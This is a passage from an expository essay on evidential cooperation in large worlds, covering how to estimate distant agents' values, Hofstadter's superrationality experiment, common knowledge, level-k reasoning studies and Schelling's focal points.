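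The participants expected a more atheist society to be less friendly but more competent, and a society with legal marijuana to be less friendly and less competent. Raw Story's *Scientists find visions of a benevolent future society motivate reform* (2013) reports that when the researchers pooled the studies, the strongest common element was what they called benevolence. People supported a change if they thought it would make others friendlier and more moral. Expected changes in crime, prosperity or technology mattered less, or mattered only for some topics.

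If distant agents have similar far values, they may care more about whether people on Earth are kind than about how well off those people are. Oesterheld finds this surprising and knows of no explicit discussion in moral philosophy of maximizing virtue. A utilitarian who took the result seriously would have to change her priorities a good deal.

Oesterheld also gives several reasons not to rely on it yet. Bain and his colleagues didn't ask how much overall welfare the imagined societies contained, so participants may have valued kindness only as a sign of welfare. Many findings in social psychology fail to replicate, and people may feel differently about aliens than about future humans. A devout Jain and a devout Salafist Muslim would disagree about what benevolence is. Oesterheld includes competence in it, although he quotes the researchers' summary, which lists competence among the things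 that mattered less.

The study has two further weaknesses as evidence about far values. When it appeared, 2050 was 37 years away, so many participants could expect to live in the society they were imagining. Support could also influence the ratings rather than result from them, since someone who already wants marijuana legalised may therefore imagine that legalisation will make people kinder.

### Modelling the processes that produce values

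The second method could in principle cover agents unlike any on Earth. Almost all agents in the universe either evolved or descend from something that did, so a good enough theory of evolution would predict their values. Biologists can check some evolutionary predictions by counting how often a trait has arisen. Eye-like organs have evolved at least 40 times on Earth, which is a reason to expect them elsewhere. Only one species on Earth has produced moral philosophy, so nobody can check predictions about the values of civilisations this way.

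Evolved agents don't necessarily want above all to reproduce, even though natural selection rewards reproduction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, explains in *Thou Art Godshatter* why humans don't. The idea of natural selection is less than two centuries old, and biologists worked out the full range of causes of reproductive success only in the last century. An animal that tried to maximise its genetic success without this knowledge would have done badly. Evolution instead gave animals separate drives, such as hunger, that tended to help them reproduce.

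An animal's drives depend on how it lives. Oesterheld points out that holding grudges benefits only social animals that can remember who wronged them. A species that builds a civilisation probably lives in groups and has a good memory, so grudges and a willingness to return favours may be common among civilisations. But because these drives evolve separately, they are unlikely to form a consistent whole, and even someone with a complete model of an alien's brain might have trouble saying what the alien wanted.

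Culture then changes what biology supplies. Oesterheld considers which values would tend to accompany superrational reasoning and suggests several:

- People whose values are rare in their own civilisation have more use for cooperation, so they may be more interested in theories of it.
- Superrationality is a strange philosophical idea with little bearing on daily life, so it should appeal to people who are open-minded and care about knowledge for its own sake.
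- Those who already think of goals as mathematical functions may see more easily that agents can have preferences about one another's worlds. That would favour game theorists, AI researchers and some ethicists.

Oesterheld acknowledges that these guesses mostly apply to civilisations like ours. An academic culture that rewarded different ways of thinking might select for different people.

Some unseen agents may be artificial minds. A civilisation might scan its members' brains and run them as software. Oesterheld expects such minds to be more willing to adopt non-causal decision theories because they could copy themselves. Many long-lasting civilisations may also build superintelligent AIs, whose goals could differ from their makers' because it is hard to program an AI with the goals one intends. If most superrational agents are AIs, even a perfect theory of how evolution shaped their makers'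 values could be wrong about the AIs' values. Some civilisations may destroy themselves or choose never to settle other planets, which affects how much weight their values should get.

Oesterheld recommends combining the two methods. A researcher would start from a value that humans hold and ask whether biological or cultural evolution would generally tend to favour it. If so, the value is probably common elsewhere, but it is probably rare if it depends on some accident of human history. He warns that it is easy to make up a story that makes any familiar human custom seem inevitable. Researchers also can't use this procedure to find a value that no human holds, unless they can think of it unaided.

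### What all intelligent agents might share

A predictor would need much less information if intelligent agents were bound to resemble one another. Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, argues that aliens would think enough like humans to hold a conversation if they wanted to. His first reason is that every mind has limited time, space and materials, and needs ways of representing objects, causes and goals to manage them. His second, which he calls *sparseness*, is that the simplest useful ideas have no close alternatives, so minds that try simple ideas before complicated ones will find the same ones.

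Minsky tested sparseness with his student Daniel Bobrow by listing the simplest possible computer programs in order. They wrote them as Turing machines, small sets of rules in a form that Alan Turing described in 1936. Among the first few thousand, some stopped at once, many erased their input and most repeated the same steps for ever. The remaining few all counted in the same way, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer. A different way of counting would have appeared only much later in the list, among far more complicated machines.

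Arithmetic is also hard to change only slightly. If someone decides that 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 must equal 0, and 4 plus 5 must equal 3. Such systems are useful in mathematics but not for keeping track of real things. Minsky concludes that anything resembling arithmetic is either arithmetic or hopelessly complicated, and he suspects the same is true of some ideas about objects, causes and goals.

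Minsky calls his own arguments very weak, and they cover concepts rather than values. An alien may have the concept of a goal and still have goals that no human would guess. Minsky says that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated things can vary in many ways, and the values of an evolved species are complicated. He also concedes that the concerns of very advanced aliens might be unintelligible to us. The experiment used only one way of writing programs, and another might have put them in a different order. At most, his arguments give a predictor some reason to think that her counterpart could understand what a trade is, but no idea what the counterpart would want from one.

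Evolutionary theory supports some predictions about aliens that don't depend on the details of life on Earth. Natural selection needs only inherited traits, variation in those traits, and a link between the traits and the number of offspring. No other known process makes living things look designed without a designer. Any alien more complicated than a self-copying molecule is therefore a product of natural selection, or was made by something that is.

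Complex life on Earth arose through a few *major transitions*, in which units that had reproduced separately became parts of something larger. Genes joined into genomes, cells into bodies, and insects into colonies. Each transition required something that removed nearly all evolutionary conflict between the parts. For instance, the cells of a human body share the same genes because they all descend from one fertilised egg. Complex aliens are probably also made of groups within groups, perhaps with more levels than life on Earth has, such as a society made of societies.

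These predictions concern bodies and evolutionary interests, so a predictor can't infer an alien's goals from them. But they give her a reason not to assume that individuals elsewhere are like human individuals. For example, a civilisation of colonies whose members couldn't reproduce alone might not value personal freedom.

Agents with different final goals often want the same means. Oesterheld observes that people try to gain money and political influence whatever direction they want society to take. This makes trade easier, because general-purpose resources can serve someone else's goals as well as their owner's. But a predictor learns little from this about how to help an agent that she can't reach. A civilisation beyond the cosmic horizon may want energy, but nobody on Earth can send it any. A predictor on Earth can help it only by bringing about something here that it values for its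 own sake.

The *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom and Armstrong have both defended, counts against all these arguments. According to the thesis, intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a superintelligent machine could in principle devote itself to making paperclips. Oesterheld similarly thinks that agents with very different values can share a decision theory. ECL depends on this, because agents who all want the same things have nothing to trade.

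The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, but a predictor needs to know which are common. Evolution and competition produce only a small fraction of possible minds. The arguments for convergence are therefore strongest for evolved agents and weakest for artificial minds whose makers failed to give them the intended goals.

### How accurate the estimate must be

Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless its goals inherit human values reliably and in detail. In his best-known example, a mind with nearly every human value except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over, could spend the rest of time replaying one perfect experience. If the values of other species are equally fragile, a predictor who gets most of a counterpart's values right may still fail to benefit that counterpart.

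Boredom may be a poor example, because any agent that does science or builds machines has to explore and avoid repeating itself, whatever its final goal is. Something like boredom would therefore be common. But an agent that only wants to mine gold would get bored with a failing method but not with gold, so it still wouldn't share the human wish for variety as an end in itself.

Oesterheld agrees that human values are fragile to some extent, but he has several objections to applying the claim here. It doesn't specify how much accuracy is necessary, and missing part of a set of values isn't always as bad as missing all of it. He would much prefer a world of repetitive happiness to one full of suffering, although he admits that this may reflect his own concern with suffering.

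He also points out that Yudkowsky was addressing a different problem, how to make an AI care about human values. An AI might know those values perfectly and still be indifferent to them. Someone who engages in ECL already wants to help and lacks only knowledge of what other agents value. This difference doesn't make her task of predicting them any easier, because she can't get that knowledge.

Oesterheld's most important reply is that someone trying to help unseen agents doesn't have to help any particular species. An AI's designers want it to serve one set of values, while she only needs to help many superrational agents, whoever they are. How much this freedom helps her depends on how values are distributed. On one of Oesterheld's two imaginary maps, values form small clusters with empty space between them, so a slightly wrong guess produces something nobody wants. On the other, they fill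 a compact region, so a slightly wrong guess helps agents slightly different from the ones she had in mind.

Suppose values lie along a line from 0 to 100, and an action helps every agent within 2 points of where it lands. There are 900 agents, and the predictor aims at 50. If the agents form three clusters of 300 at 20, 50 and 80, landing on 50 helps 300 of them, but landing on 55 helps none. If they are spread evenly between 30 and 70, landing on 50 or 55 helps 90. On average, she helps more agents when they are clustered than when they are evenly spread only if she hits her target more than 30 per cent of the time.

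Nobody knows whether values across the universe form separate clusters or vary continuously. On Earth, they cluster around religions, nations and political camps. Many people hold the moral views of the Bible, many hold those of the Quran, and few hold an even mixture. Oesterheld thinks the gaps between clusters are partly accidents of history. With slightly different luck, the Bible might have required fasting during Ramadan, and in a large enough universe there are places where it does. He expects such variants to be about as common as the versions found here.

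Even so, a near miss benefits the predictor only if the agents she helps by accident are superrational cooperators.

### Correcting preferences for ignorance

A thirsty woman asks to drink from a man's glass, not knowing that it contains poison. Most people would say he should refuse, because she wouldn't want the drink if she knew. In cases like this, Oesterheld distinguishes her stated preference from her *idealised* preference, the one she would have with better information. A predictor must also choose which of the two to estimate for whole civilisations. If most people accept eating meat but might reject it after learning about factory farms, it isn't obvious whether reducing meat-eating would count as a favour to them.

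Arguments are harder to deal with than facts. A piece of scripture might change someone's values by hypnotising him, and nobody would want a distant cooperator to count the result as his true preference. People's judgements can also depend on the order in which they consider thought experiments, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman found even among professional philosophers in a 2012 study. If someone settles on whichever position he hears a good case for first, there may be no single set of values he would reach on reflection.

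Oesterheld proposes idealising each agent's values in the way that agent would approve of, because doing so is evidence that others will do the same for him. He concedes that this solves the problem only in theory. A predictor who is unsure what another agent wants will be even less sure how that agent would want its values corrected. Even the difference between near and far values might be an error that reflection would remove. Abstract thinking makes people more open to other points of view, but also overconfident about how well they understand things.

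Idealising also tempts the predictor to find her own views in others. She knows the arguments for her own position best and finds them most convincing, so she will tend to think that anyone well informed would agree with her. Oesterheld uses his own views as an example. He thinks many environmentalists would change their minds about preserving nature if they understood how much wild animals suffer, and he could go on to conclude that, deep down, they want humans to destroy natural habitats. But an environmentalist could equally decide that Oesterheld has never properly contemplated the beauty of nature, and spread wilderness to other planets on his behalf. Similarly, a mother might conclude that everyone would put her son first if they spent enough time with him.

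If someone estimating other agents' values corrects those values until they match her own, she no longer has a reason to cooperate with them. She will act as she would have anyway and describe it as a favour to them. If her reasoning is linked to theirs, she should expect them to correct her values to match their own.

### Acting on very little knowledge

Some useful actions need no knowledge of what distant agents value. Oesterheld suggests studying the question, spreading the idea of superrational cooperation, and making sure that future AIs will engage in it. Successors with better theories of evolution and far more computing power could then work out what to do. They won't be able to observe distant agents either, so their only advantage would be better modelling. The plan also depends on these successors still wanting to cooperate.

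Other actions can be chosen with only a little knowledge of what unseen agents want. Aliens surely care less than humans do about the Bible or the United States, and many of them probably care about satisfying the preferences of at least some other agents. Oesterheld concludes that widely shared concerns should get more attention than local ones. Suppose each of ten civilisations has 10 units of resources and gives a weight of 0.6 to its own traditions and 0.4 to reducing suffering anywhere. A civilisation deciding alone would spend everything on its traditions, because 10 × 0.6 is more than 10 × 0.4. If all ten do this, each gets 6, but if they all reduce suffering instead, each gets 100 × 0.4, or 40, because it values the reductions made by all ten.

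A civilisation that cared only about its traditions would lose everything in this arrangement, and Oesterheld accepts that such agents may exist. Others may want to secure some local good before giving anything to shared causes, as most people do with their own well-being. However, local concerns partly cancel out, since some people love a given nation or religion and others dislike it. Many groups value respect for authority, but each means its own authorities, so promoting obedience on Earth does nothing for a traditionalist in another galaxy.

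The weight a concern deserves depends both on how many agents share it and on how strongly their choices are linked to the predictor's. Suppose that four times as many agents share her wish to reduce suffering as share her detailed picture of a good society, but the choices of the first group are only half as strongly linked to hers. The wish to reduce suffering then deserves twice the weight of the detailed picture.

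The Center on Long-Term Risk's blog post *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (MSR is Oesterheld's older name for ECL) suggests a rule that requires even less knowledge, under which each agent mainly helps the value systems it already knows. A human following this rule would help other human value systems and could expect aliens to help the value systems around them. However, the rule favours values simple enough for many civilisations to think of, such as forms of utilitarianism, and may leave out values that only a few understand.

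The same post describes how rules of this kind go wrong. It gives the example of a group called the Straightforwardists, whose aims are popular everywhere. They might decide not to think very hard about other people's values, because they expect that if everyone thinks crudely, everyone will support popular aims. But they accept crude thinking only because it favors their own aims. Agents with rare values don't have that reason, so the Straightforwardists' choice is poor evidence that those agents will also think crudely. To benefit from a rule, a group must choose it for reasons that its partners share.

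Many people have objected to Oesterheld in private that nobody will ever know how common any other value system is, so each agent should simply pursue its own values. He replies that they don't know how common their own values are either. Someone who grew up on a planet where everyone agreed might be justified in giving little weight to any other particular set of values, but people on Earth can see that others disagree with them and that many of those other views are about as common as their own.

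This reply is a convincing objection to assuming that one's own values are typical, but it leaves out two advantages of those values. A superrational reasoner knows from her own case that her values can coexist with superrationality, but she may not know this about her neighbour's values. She also knows in much more detail how to serve her own values.

How much an agent's ignorance of what others want matters depends on what she would have to give up to help them. Suppose she can produce either 10 units of value for her own goals or 100 for another agent's, but has only a 20 per cent chance of judging correctly what the other agent wants, and achieves nothing if she is wrong. If all the agents are in this position and all choose to help, each gives up 10 units and can expect to receive 20. The exchange stops being worthwhile if the chance of judging correctly falls below 10 per cent. She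 needs a better chance than that if the others might choose differently from her.

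## Predicting a choice from shared reasoning

A predictor who knows exactly what another agent wants still has to work out what it will do, and she may be able to do so by solving its problem herself. Hofstadter gives the example of a girl in New Hampshire and a boy in California who both divide 507 by 13. If both are good at arithmetic, either can predict the other's answer by doing the division. He argues that rational people can predict one another's choices in the same way.

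### The argument from symmetry

Hofstadter made his case in a *Scientific American* column of June 1983. It has six steps:

1. All the players are rational, so each accepts whatever answer reasoning leads to.
2. They all know this about one another, know that they all know it, and so on.
3. The problem has one rational answer, as a sum does.
4. All the players will therefore give the same answer.
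5. The choice is therefore between everyone sending C and everyone sending D.
6. Each player earns more if everyone sends C, so C is the rational answer.

He supports step 3 by saying that a valid argument must convince every rational thinker, because otherwise its conclusion would be a matter of preference. Step 2 rules out a rational player who sends D because she doubts the others.

The argument doesn't require one player's choice to affect another's. Hofstadter imagines a pile of sealed envelopes containing other people's answers to the division problem. Someone about to seal her own answer, 49, checks it and changes it to 39. She now expects the envelopes to contain 39s, although nothing inside them has changed. He thinks a player who changes her mind about C or D should likewise revise what she expects the other players to choose.

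He also compares the hope of being the only defector to a problem about concerts. You and Jane have the same taste in music, and two concerts take place on the same night. You would like Jane to go to the one you miss, because her report would be almost as good as hearing it yourself. But the similarity that makes her report valuable also means she will choose the same concert as you.

In some games, the best shared policy is to choose at random. In what Hofstadter calls the Platonia Dilemma, a trillionaire offers a billion dollars to whichever of twenty people asks for it, provided nobody else does. If they all ask or all stay silent, nobody wins. Their best shared policy is for each to ask with probability 1/20, which gives a 38 per cent chance that exactly one person asks. To work out this probability, they need to know how many players there are. If there were 200 and each still asked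 with probability 1/20, the chance of a winner would be about 0.04 per cent. Nobody knows how many civilisations might face a problem like this together.

### The game with twenty friends

In Hofstadter's original version of the donation game, each friend's letter counted as a move against each of the other nineteen, with these payoffs:

| | The other sends C | The other sends D |
|---|---|---|
| A player who sends C gets | $3 | $0 |
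| A player who sends D gets | $5 | $1 |

If *m* of the other nineteen players cooperate, a cooperator earns 3*m* dollars and a defector earns 4*m* + 19. Everyone gets $57 if all twenty cooperate and $19 if all defect, while a lone defector gets $95. Hofstadter asked his friends not to consult anyone and to earn as much as they could for themselves, without caring whether they beat the others.

Fourteen defected and earned $43 each. The six cooperators earned $15 each.

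Several defectors relied on dominance. David Policansky compared the game to choosing between two buttons when all he knew was that D paid more. Robert Axelrod, whose research had shown how well cooperative strategies do when the game is repeated, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Another friend lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it when his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's.

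The cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter reports didn't use his argument either. Chris Morgan tossed a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better spending $3 earned by cooperating than $10 earned by defecting. Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector.

The experiment is a poor test of the argument, because the friends had little reason to accept step 2. The letter described them all as very bright, and Hofstadter later wished he had added that they were all rational and that everyone had been told this. A player who had thought of Hofstadter's argument could reasonably doubt that the others had, and expect to earn more by choosing D.

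The results do show how well different methods predicted the friends' choices. Hofstadter expected most of them to follow his reasoning, and they didn't. He also wrongly expected Brenner to defect, and he predicted the reverse of what Dorothy and Peter Denning, a married couple, each chose. But when about a third of the replies were in, with five defections and two cooperations, he considered projecting a final result of about 14 defections to 6 cooperations, which was exactly right.

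Scott Buresh made nearly the same forecast without seeing any replies. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and predicted six or seven cooperators. He then calculated that D would pay better and defected. Buresh used his own wavering as a sample of how people like him react, and he didn't need to know which answer was rational. A predictor who can't observe any of the players could do the same if she is typical of them.

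### Where game theorists disagree

Game theorists can accept steps 1 and 2 and still conclude that everyone should send D. Their standard account of what follows from these assumptions comes from separate 1984 papers by Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce. An option is *rationalizable* if a player could have a reason to choose it while believing that the others are rational, that they believe the same of her, and so on. In a two-player game, theorists find these options by deleting each player's dominated options, then any that become dominated as a result, and so on until no dominated options remain.

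In Hofstadter's game, this takes one round. D pays *m* + 19 dollars more than C, which is at least $19 whatever the others do, so only D remains. In other games, the procedure removes nothing. If two people want to meet and each can go to one of two cafés, both choices are rationalizable, and neither person can work out from their shared rationality where the other will be.

A stricter procedure also removes any option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. The options left are *admissible*. A game can be written as a table of payoffs or as a tree of successive moves, and two strangers might represent the same game differently. *Common Reasoning About Admissibility* (Bicchieri and Schulte, 1996) shows that this need not lead to different predictions. In finite games where players remember what they have done and learned, reasoning about admissibility in the table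 leaves the same strategies as a matching form of reasoning in the tree.

Oesterheld cites the game theorist Ken Binmore, a critic of reasoning like Hofstadter's, for the standard verdict that D is correct. Critics can accept that rational players will all send the same letter, but they object to step 5, which turns that prediction into a claim about what each player is choosing between. If D is the rational answer, a player who sends C has made a mistake that the others have no reason to repeat, and she gets nothing instead of $57. She should expect the others to send C too only if C is the rational answer, which the argument was supposed to prove.

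On this view, the comparison with arithmetic is misleading. The answer to 507 divided by 13 doesn't depend on which answer the pupils want everyone to give. If someone promised every pupil $57 on condition that they all wrote 49, the answer would still be 39.

Hofstadter admits that the word "choice" is misleading, because his players work out an answer rather than simply pick one. But he thinks a player who trusts her own reasoning can't assume that she alone will reach her conclusion. The more convincing she finds her argument for D, the more confident she should be that it has convinced the others too, so she should expect $19. If she instead finds an argument for C equally convincing, she should expect $57.

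The two sides therefore disagree about what a player should hold fixed when she compares C with D. Someone looking for rationalizable options holds her beliefs about the others fixed, while Hofstadter lets those beliefs change with her own answer. This is the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory again, and common knowledge that all the players are rational doesn't settle it. The models of players' reasoning in Cubitt and Sugden's *Common reasoning in games* (2014) can represent common knowledge of any consistent standard of rational choice, so a predictor still has to know which standard her counterpart uses.

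Oesterheld distinguishes between versions of the game where the organiser picks players who are rational and versions where he picks players who think alike. Players who think alike may send the same letter even if the problem has no single rational answer or they all make the same mistake.

### Where common knowledge can come from

Step 2 requires common knowledge. The philosopher David Lewis explained in *Convention* (1969) how people might have such knowledge even though it involves an endless series of levels. His account relies on *common reasoning*, in which people reach a conclusion by steps that each person has reason to think the others will also take.

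Suppose Hofstadter had gathered his friends in one room and read the payoffs aloud. On Lewis's account, the payoffs become common knowledge if four conditions hold:

- Everyone in the room has reason to believe that the announcement took place.
- The announcement gives each of them reason to believe that all the others have reason to believe this too.
- It gives each of them reason to believe that the payoffs are as he described them.
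- Each has reason to believe that the others draw the same conclusions from it.

Ann, one of the friends, then has reason to believe that another friend, Bob, heard the announcement and draws the same conclusions from it as she does. She therefore has reason to believe that he has reason to believe the announced payoffs. Bob can reason the same way about her, and she has reason to believe that he can, which adds another level to what she has reason to believe. Each further level follows by the same kind of step.

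Nobody has to go through all these steps, because people can have a reason to believe something without thinking about it. Lewis later regretted the name "common knowledge", since people can have reason to believe something false. If Hofstadter had misread a payoff, people could just as easily have had reason to believe the wrong figure, reason to believe that others had reason to believe it, and so on.

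*Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003), by Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden, reconstructs Lewis's theory more formally. Mainstream game theorists had taken the concept of common knowledge from later writers who defined it independently, and Cubitt and Sugden think they therefore overlooked some of the best features of Lewis's version. Philosophers still disagree about how his argument works. In *Reasoning with reasons* (2023), Vromen finds gaps in it and argues that two major attempts to formalise it both miss a crucial aspect.

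Two civilisations that can't communicate have no announcement to start from, but they might start from a fact that anyone thinking about the problem could discover, such as that both would gain if each helped the other. Lewis's second condition is then much harder to meet. Each civilisation needs reason to believe that the other exists, has thought about the problem, has noticed the same fact, and draws the same conclusion from it. The last of these is plausible for arithmetic but doubtful for decision theory, since even human philosophers disagree about Newcomb's Problem.

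### The electronic mail game

In 1989, the economist Ariel Rubinstein described a game in which many levels of knowledge are not nearly as good as full common knowledge. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* analyses, two players, Lizzi and Joanna, each choose A or B. There is a 51 per cent chance that A is the right option for both and a 49 per cent chance that B is, and only Lizzi sees which is right.

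If B is right, Lizzi's computer automatically emails Joanna's, which automatically confirms receipt. Lizzi's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a small probability ε of getting lost. Each player sees how many messages her own computer has sent, and then chooses.

Simple payoffs show why this is a problem. If both choose the right option, each gets 2. A player who chooses B loses 4 unless B is right and the other player chooses it too. Any other result pays 0. The players then reason like this:

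- **Lizzi's computer has sent nothing.** She knows that A is right and chooses it.
- **Joanna's computer has sent nothing.** Either A is right, which had a probability of 0.51, or B is right and the first message got lost, which had a probability of 0.49ε. The first possibility is much likelier, so she chooses A.
- **Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no reply.** Either her message got lost or Joanna's reply did. It is slightly likelier that hers did, because Joanna's computer replies only if the message arrives. If it got lost, Joanna chooses A. Lizzi therefore expects to lose more than 1 by choosing B, and she chooses A.
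- **Joanna's computer has sent one message and received no reply.** Her own message is again the likelier one to have been lost, and in that case Lizzi chooses A. So Joanna does too.

The same reasoning applies however many messages get through. If ε is 1 per cent, an average of 99 messages arrive before one is lost. By then both players know that B is right, know that the other knows, and so on through dozens of levels, but they still choose A and get nothing.

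*Faulty Communication* finds that the result also holds with more realistic timing, and with larger groups who meet publicly but never all at once. But it depends on other features of the game. Each player must be certain that both are rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Without that assumption, they can choose B. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator keeps the two players equally well informed. If messages fail rarely enough, they can coordinate on the riskier, more rewarding option even with only *mutual knowledge*, meaning both know which game they are playing but may not know that the other knows.

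Agents that can't communicate don't face the problem of a last unconfirmed message. They may also be equally ignorant of each other, which is closer to the version with the mediator. But Rubinstein's game shows that a predictor can't assume a few levels of "they know that we know" are enough.

### How many steps people take

Real people rarely follow such long chains of reasoning. Economists measure how many steps people take by having them play a guessing game. Everyone chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. If a player expects the others to choose at random, she expects an average of 50 and chooses 33. If she expects them all to reason this way, she chooses 22, and further steps take her to 15, then 10, and on towards 0. This is called *level-k* reasoning, where *k* is the number of steps.

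Common knowledge of rationality also leads to 0, but through different reasoning. Two thirds of the average can't be more than 67, so a rational player never needs to choose a higher number. If everyone knows this, nobody needs to go above 44, then 30, and so on down to 0.

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995), 67 people played this game in four groups for a prize of about $13 a round. In the first round, the average was 36.7 and nobody chose 0. Almost half of the choices were close to 33 or 22, and at most a tenth were at the levels for three or more steps of reasoning. Two thirds of the average was about 25, so people who stopped after two steps did well, and anyone who had reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost.

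Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each one. The groups' averages started between 33 and 40 and ended between 3 and 17. Nagel found little sign that people were thinking more steps ahead in later rounds. Most still took about two steps, but they now started from the previous round's average instead of from 50. Agents who can't observe each other never see a previous round, so the first-round results are the relevant ones for predicting their choices.

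Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, start from the idea that people differ in how many steps they take and underestimate how many others take. A player who takes no steps chooses at random. One who takes *k* steps assumes that everyone else takes fewer than *k*, and correctly guesses how common each lower number is. The share of players who take *k* steps is

*f*(*k*) = *e*^(−τ) × τ^*k* ÷ *k*!,

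where τ is the average number of steps. With τ at 1.5, a player who takes two steps thinks that 40 per cent of the others choose at random and 60 per cent say 33. She expects an average of 40 and says 27, whereas a level-k reasoner says 22. The difference increases with the number of steps:

| Steps | Share of players if τ = 1.5 | Level-k choice | Cognitive hierarchy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
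| 1 | 33% | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 25% | 22 | 27 |
| 3 | 13% | 15 | 24 |
| 4 | 5% | 10 | 23 |

In 24 sets of data from games like this, the mean estimate of τ was 1.61 and the median was 1.30. Camerer and colleagues found large differences between groups of people:

| Group | Average choice | Estimated τ |
|---|---|---|
| Game theorists | 19.1 | 3.7 |
| Caltech students | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Portfolio managers | 24.3 | 2.8 |
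| US high school students | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| 80-year-olds | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| Chief executives | 37.9 | 1.0 |

The 60 estimates from other kinds of game had a median of 1.55, and half were between 0.98 and 2.21. In every set of these games, the model fitted people's choices better than the standard assumption of equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best reply to what the others actually do.

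The model also clearly fails in a guessing game with only two players. The lower number always wins, so anyone who takes even one step of reasoning should choose 0, but far fewer people did so than the model implies. It also did badly in three games where many people chose the equilibrium option, although no number of steps leads to it.

In some games, people reach something close to equilibrium at once. In one such game, players decide separately whether to enter a market with room for only some of them. Entrants earn 1 if there is room for all of them and 0 if there isn't, while those who stay out earn 0.5. The number who enter usually rises with the room available, even though the players can't talk to each other. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that to a psychologist this "looks like magic". Camerer and colleagues explain it by differences in how many steps of reasoning players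 take. Those who take more steps enter when they expect too few others to enter and stay out when they expect too many. A predictor can forecast roughly how many players will enter such a game without knowing what any one of them will do.

### When one more step changes the forecast

In the guessing game, each further step of level-k reasoning lowers the forecast by a third, so a predictor who doesn't know how many steps her counterpart takes can't say whether it will choose 33 or 3. The cognitive hierarchy model avoids this problem because players who think further still allow for those who think less, so their choices level off. They settle at about 25 if τ, the average number of thinking steps, is 1, about 22 if it is 1.5, and about 16 if it is 3. The predictor therefore still needs a value for τ, and nobody has estimated one for an alien civilisation.

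In other games, the forecast keeps reversing. A player in Hofstadter's game may conclude that everyone will cooperate, see that she could then earn $95 by defecting, and realise that everyone else can see this too. But if they all defect, each gets only $19, so she again has a reason to want everyone to cooperate. Buresh told Hofstadter that he went back and forth like this before settling on D. If a player's forecast depends on whether she stops after an odd or an even number of steps, she still hasn't worked out what the others will do.

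Further steps of reasoning can also turn a small doubt into a large one. The logician Bob Wolf suggested a game to Hofstadter in which twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes their button gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who didn't push get nothing. Hofstadter thought it was obvious that nobody should push. Wolf said he would push even if the other players were all logicians.

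Holding back is worthwhile only if there is more than a 10 per cent chance that all nineteen others do the same. If a player thinks that each of them independently has a 95 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that they all do is 38 per cent, and she expects $377 from holding back. If she lowers the figure for each player to 88 per cent, she expects only $88 and should push. Hofstadter describes how she might lower her estimate after noticing her own hesitation, which leads her to conclude that the others are probably hesitating too and makes her more doubtful. He calls this *reverberant doubt*, and suggests that clever players may be more prone to it because they see the danger sooner.

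Camerer and colleagues analyse games of the same form and find that larger groups are more likely to end up with the safe but worse result. With Wolf's payoffs, their model predicts that everyone who takes at least one step of reasoning will hold back in groups of up to four and push in groups of five or more. Evidential cooperation in large worlds is less fragile in this respect, at least in Treutlein's model, because contributions from different places add up and one defector doesn't cancel what everyone else contributes.

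A forecast can also be wrong even when further steps of reasoning wouldn't change it. In the guessing game, unlimited reasoning about rational players leaves zero as the only choice, but none of Nagel's 67 players chose it in the first round.

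## Choosing the same option when several are reasonable

In the earlier example of two people choosing between two cafés, neither can work out where to go from their shared rationality, because meeting at either café is an equilibrium. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden call this a puzzle for game theory, because real players often coordinate remarkably well in such games even though the theory's standard assumptions don't select one equilibrium.

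Suppose two agents want to choose the same café but can't communicate. Exact copies in identical surroundings would do so even without a reason to prefer that café, but if the agents are only similar, one café needs to stand out to both of them.

### Schelling's focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) considers a husband and wife who lose each other in a shop. The husband can't simply predict where his wife will go, because she will go where she predicts he will go. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too, such as the lost-and-found counter. Such a place is a *focal point*, an option that people choose because they expect others to find it the obvious choice.

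Schelling tried problems of this kind on what he called an unscientific sample of respondents, who succeeded only if their answers matched:

| Problem | Most common answer | How many gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Say heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| Tick a square in a four-by-four grid | Upper left corner | 24 of 41 |
| Write a positive number | 1 | Two fifths |
| Name a sum of money | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |
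| Divide $100 into two piles | $50 and $50 | 36 of 41 |
| Vote with the majority in a second ballot | The narrow leader of the first ballot | 20 of 22 |
| Meet somewhere on a map | The bridge | 7 of 8 |

Two of these respondents, drawn at random, would match about three times in four on heads or tails and at least a third of the time on the grid. Random guessing would match half the time on heads or tails and one time in sixteen on the grid. Schelling also asked people to meet a stranger in New York on a given date, without telling them where or at what time. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

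Schelling thinks a focal point has to be both prominent and unique. A lost-and-found counter doesn't help people find each other if the shop has several. Prominence also depends on who is looking. His respondents lived in New Haven, Connecticut, which may be why they thought of Grand Central. Ordinary people lost in a circular area might head for its centre, but only people with mathematical training would expect to meet at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. Schelling suggests that poets may be better than logicians at finding focal points.

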